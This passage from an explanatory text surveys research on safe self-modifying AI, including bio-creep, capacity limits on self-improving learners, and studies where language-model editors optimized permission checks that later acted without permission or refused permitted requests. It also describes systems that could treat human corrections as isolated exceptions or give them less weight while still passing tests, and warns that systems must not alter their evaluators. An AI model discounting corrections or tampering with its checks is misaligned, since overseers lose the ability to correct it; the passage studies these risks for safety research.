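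A looser standard can let quality decline gradually. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem, called "bio-creep", in medical prediction software in 2021. If a regulator approves every update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by ten points over ten updates. Requiring a strict improvement at each step prevents this, provided that the scoring method stays the same. As with the proof checker, the system must not be able to alter the evaluator or the budget records.

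### When learning guarantees survive

A self-modifying learner can also change what it is able to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when it can do this while keeping a guarantee that its success on past examples will carry over to new ones.

Whether a perfect fit to the examples is evidence that a model has found a real pattern depends on the capacity of the family it comes from. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each model in a family sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial of degree up to 9 is positive or negative. This family can produce any labelling of 10 different numbers, so fitting 10 examples perfectly is no evidence of a real pattern. With thousands of examples, a perfect fit would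 be strong evidence.

If the learner can raise the degree whenever this improves its fit, each increase looks like progress, but without a limit the degree can keep growing as fast as the amount of data. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every possible source of data still holds after self-modification exactly when the whole set of models the learner might reach has a fixed limit on its capacity.

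The capacity limit has to apply to the versions taken together, because limiting each one separately would not limit their combined capacity. Each version might contain only one possible rule, which gives it a capacity of 0, while all the versions together include every possible rule.

One proposal is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. The new version must beat the old one on validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of models with limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the first version is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the best model in the family is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

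Unlike the tests in Statistical Gödel Machines, these gates can keep reusing the same validation data. The error bound covers every model in the family at once, so it holds whichever one the learner proposes next. This no longer holds if anyone chooses the family or the margin after looking at the validation data.

Under the theorem, a learner without a limit has no guarantee that holds for all data, but it may still do very well on the data it meets. The theorem doesn't affect a program with a separate safety proof. For example, the limiter behind a neural controller works however badly the controller has learned.

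In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the result to human correction. A system with too much capacity for the amount of feedback it gets could learn each correction as an isolated exception and otherwise carry on as before. A system might also give corrections less weight while still passing its usual tests. They conclude that a self-modifying system must remain "teachable" as well as behave acceptably now. This requirement would be a useful addition to an acceptance check, but nobody can yet state it precisely enough to prove it for a large system.

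### Failures that persist after somebody finds them

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives up proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code and uses test results to help choose which ones to develop further. It can therefore use many changes that no proof search would justify. But a benchmark score only records how an agent did on certain tests at a certain time, and it comes with no error budget.

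In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) examined what happens when such records go out of date. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that had to check permission before acting. Every program started out correct, and the models mostly tried to make it more efficient. A typical optimization was to remember a permission and check it again only when the user's token changed.

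After four generations, the researchers added a rule that let someone further up withdraw a permission without changing the token. The original programs stayed correct because they checked permission on every request. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 acted without permission, although all had passed every earlier test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted requests instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

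The researchers then continued all 72 histories under different rules. They varied whether a program had to pass the new tests before it could run, and whether it had to pass them before the editor could work from it:

| Who must pass the new tests | Unsafe programs at the end | Fully correct programs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program being edited | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program that runs | 0 | 72 |
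| Both | 0 | 72 |

Separate tests with new combinations of events still found up to two unsafe programs in the last two rows, so the new tests had missed some too.

A second study used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring, together with another open-source system. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept the same unsafe program ranked first through 100 edits, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. Updating the scores fixed all 22 on the main tests. The researchers supplied their own tasks and evaluator, so this wasn't a test of the full Darwin Gödel Machine.

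Proofs can go out of date in the same way. The induction for the acceptance check assumed one fixed specification. When the specification changes, the old proof remains valid but no longer shows that the running program is safe, so somebody has to check that program again before checking its successors.

The rule "otherwise keep the current program" becomes dangerous when the current program itself fails its tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors the same 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 cases across the two editors, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while going back to the original program made them all safe. The original was a good fallback only because it still passed the tests. If no stored program passes, the researchers pause execution, which is harmless for these small tasks but might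 not be for a car.

Which program the editor worked from also mattered. In another comparison, 14 of 42 failed programs were still unsafe after six generations when the editor worked from the failed code, but only one was when it worked from the original program. The size of the difference depended on the editor.

Programs could still make useful changes under these precautions. In a larger study of 288 matched sets of runs, programs that had to pass the full tests were fully correct at the end and had cut the resources they needed to run by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting those used for testing. However, the tasks were small, and the experiments relied on correct original programs, editors that didn't change and tests that the programs couldn't alter.
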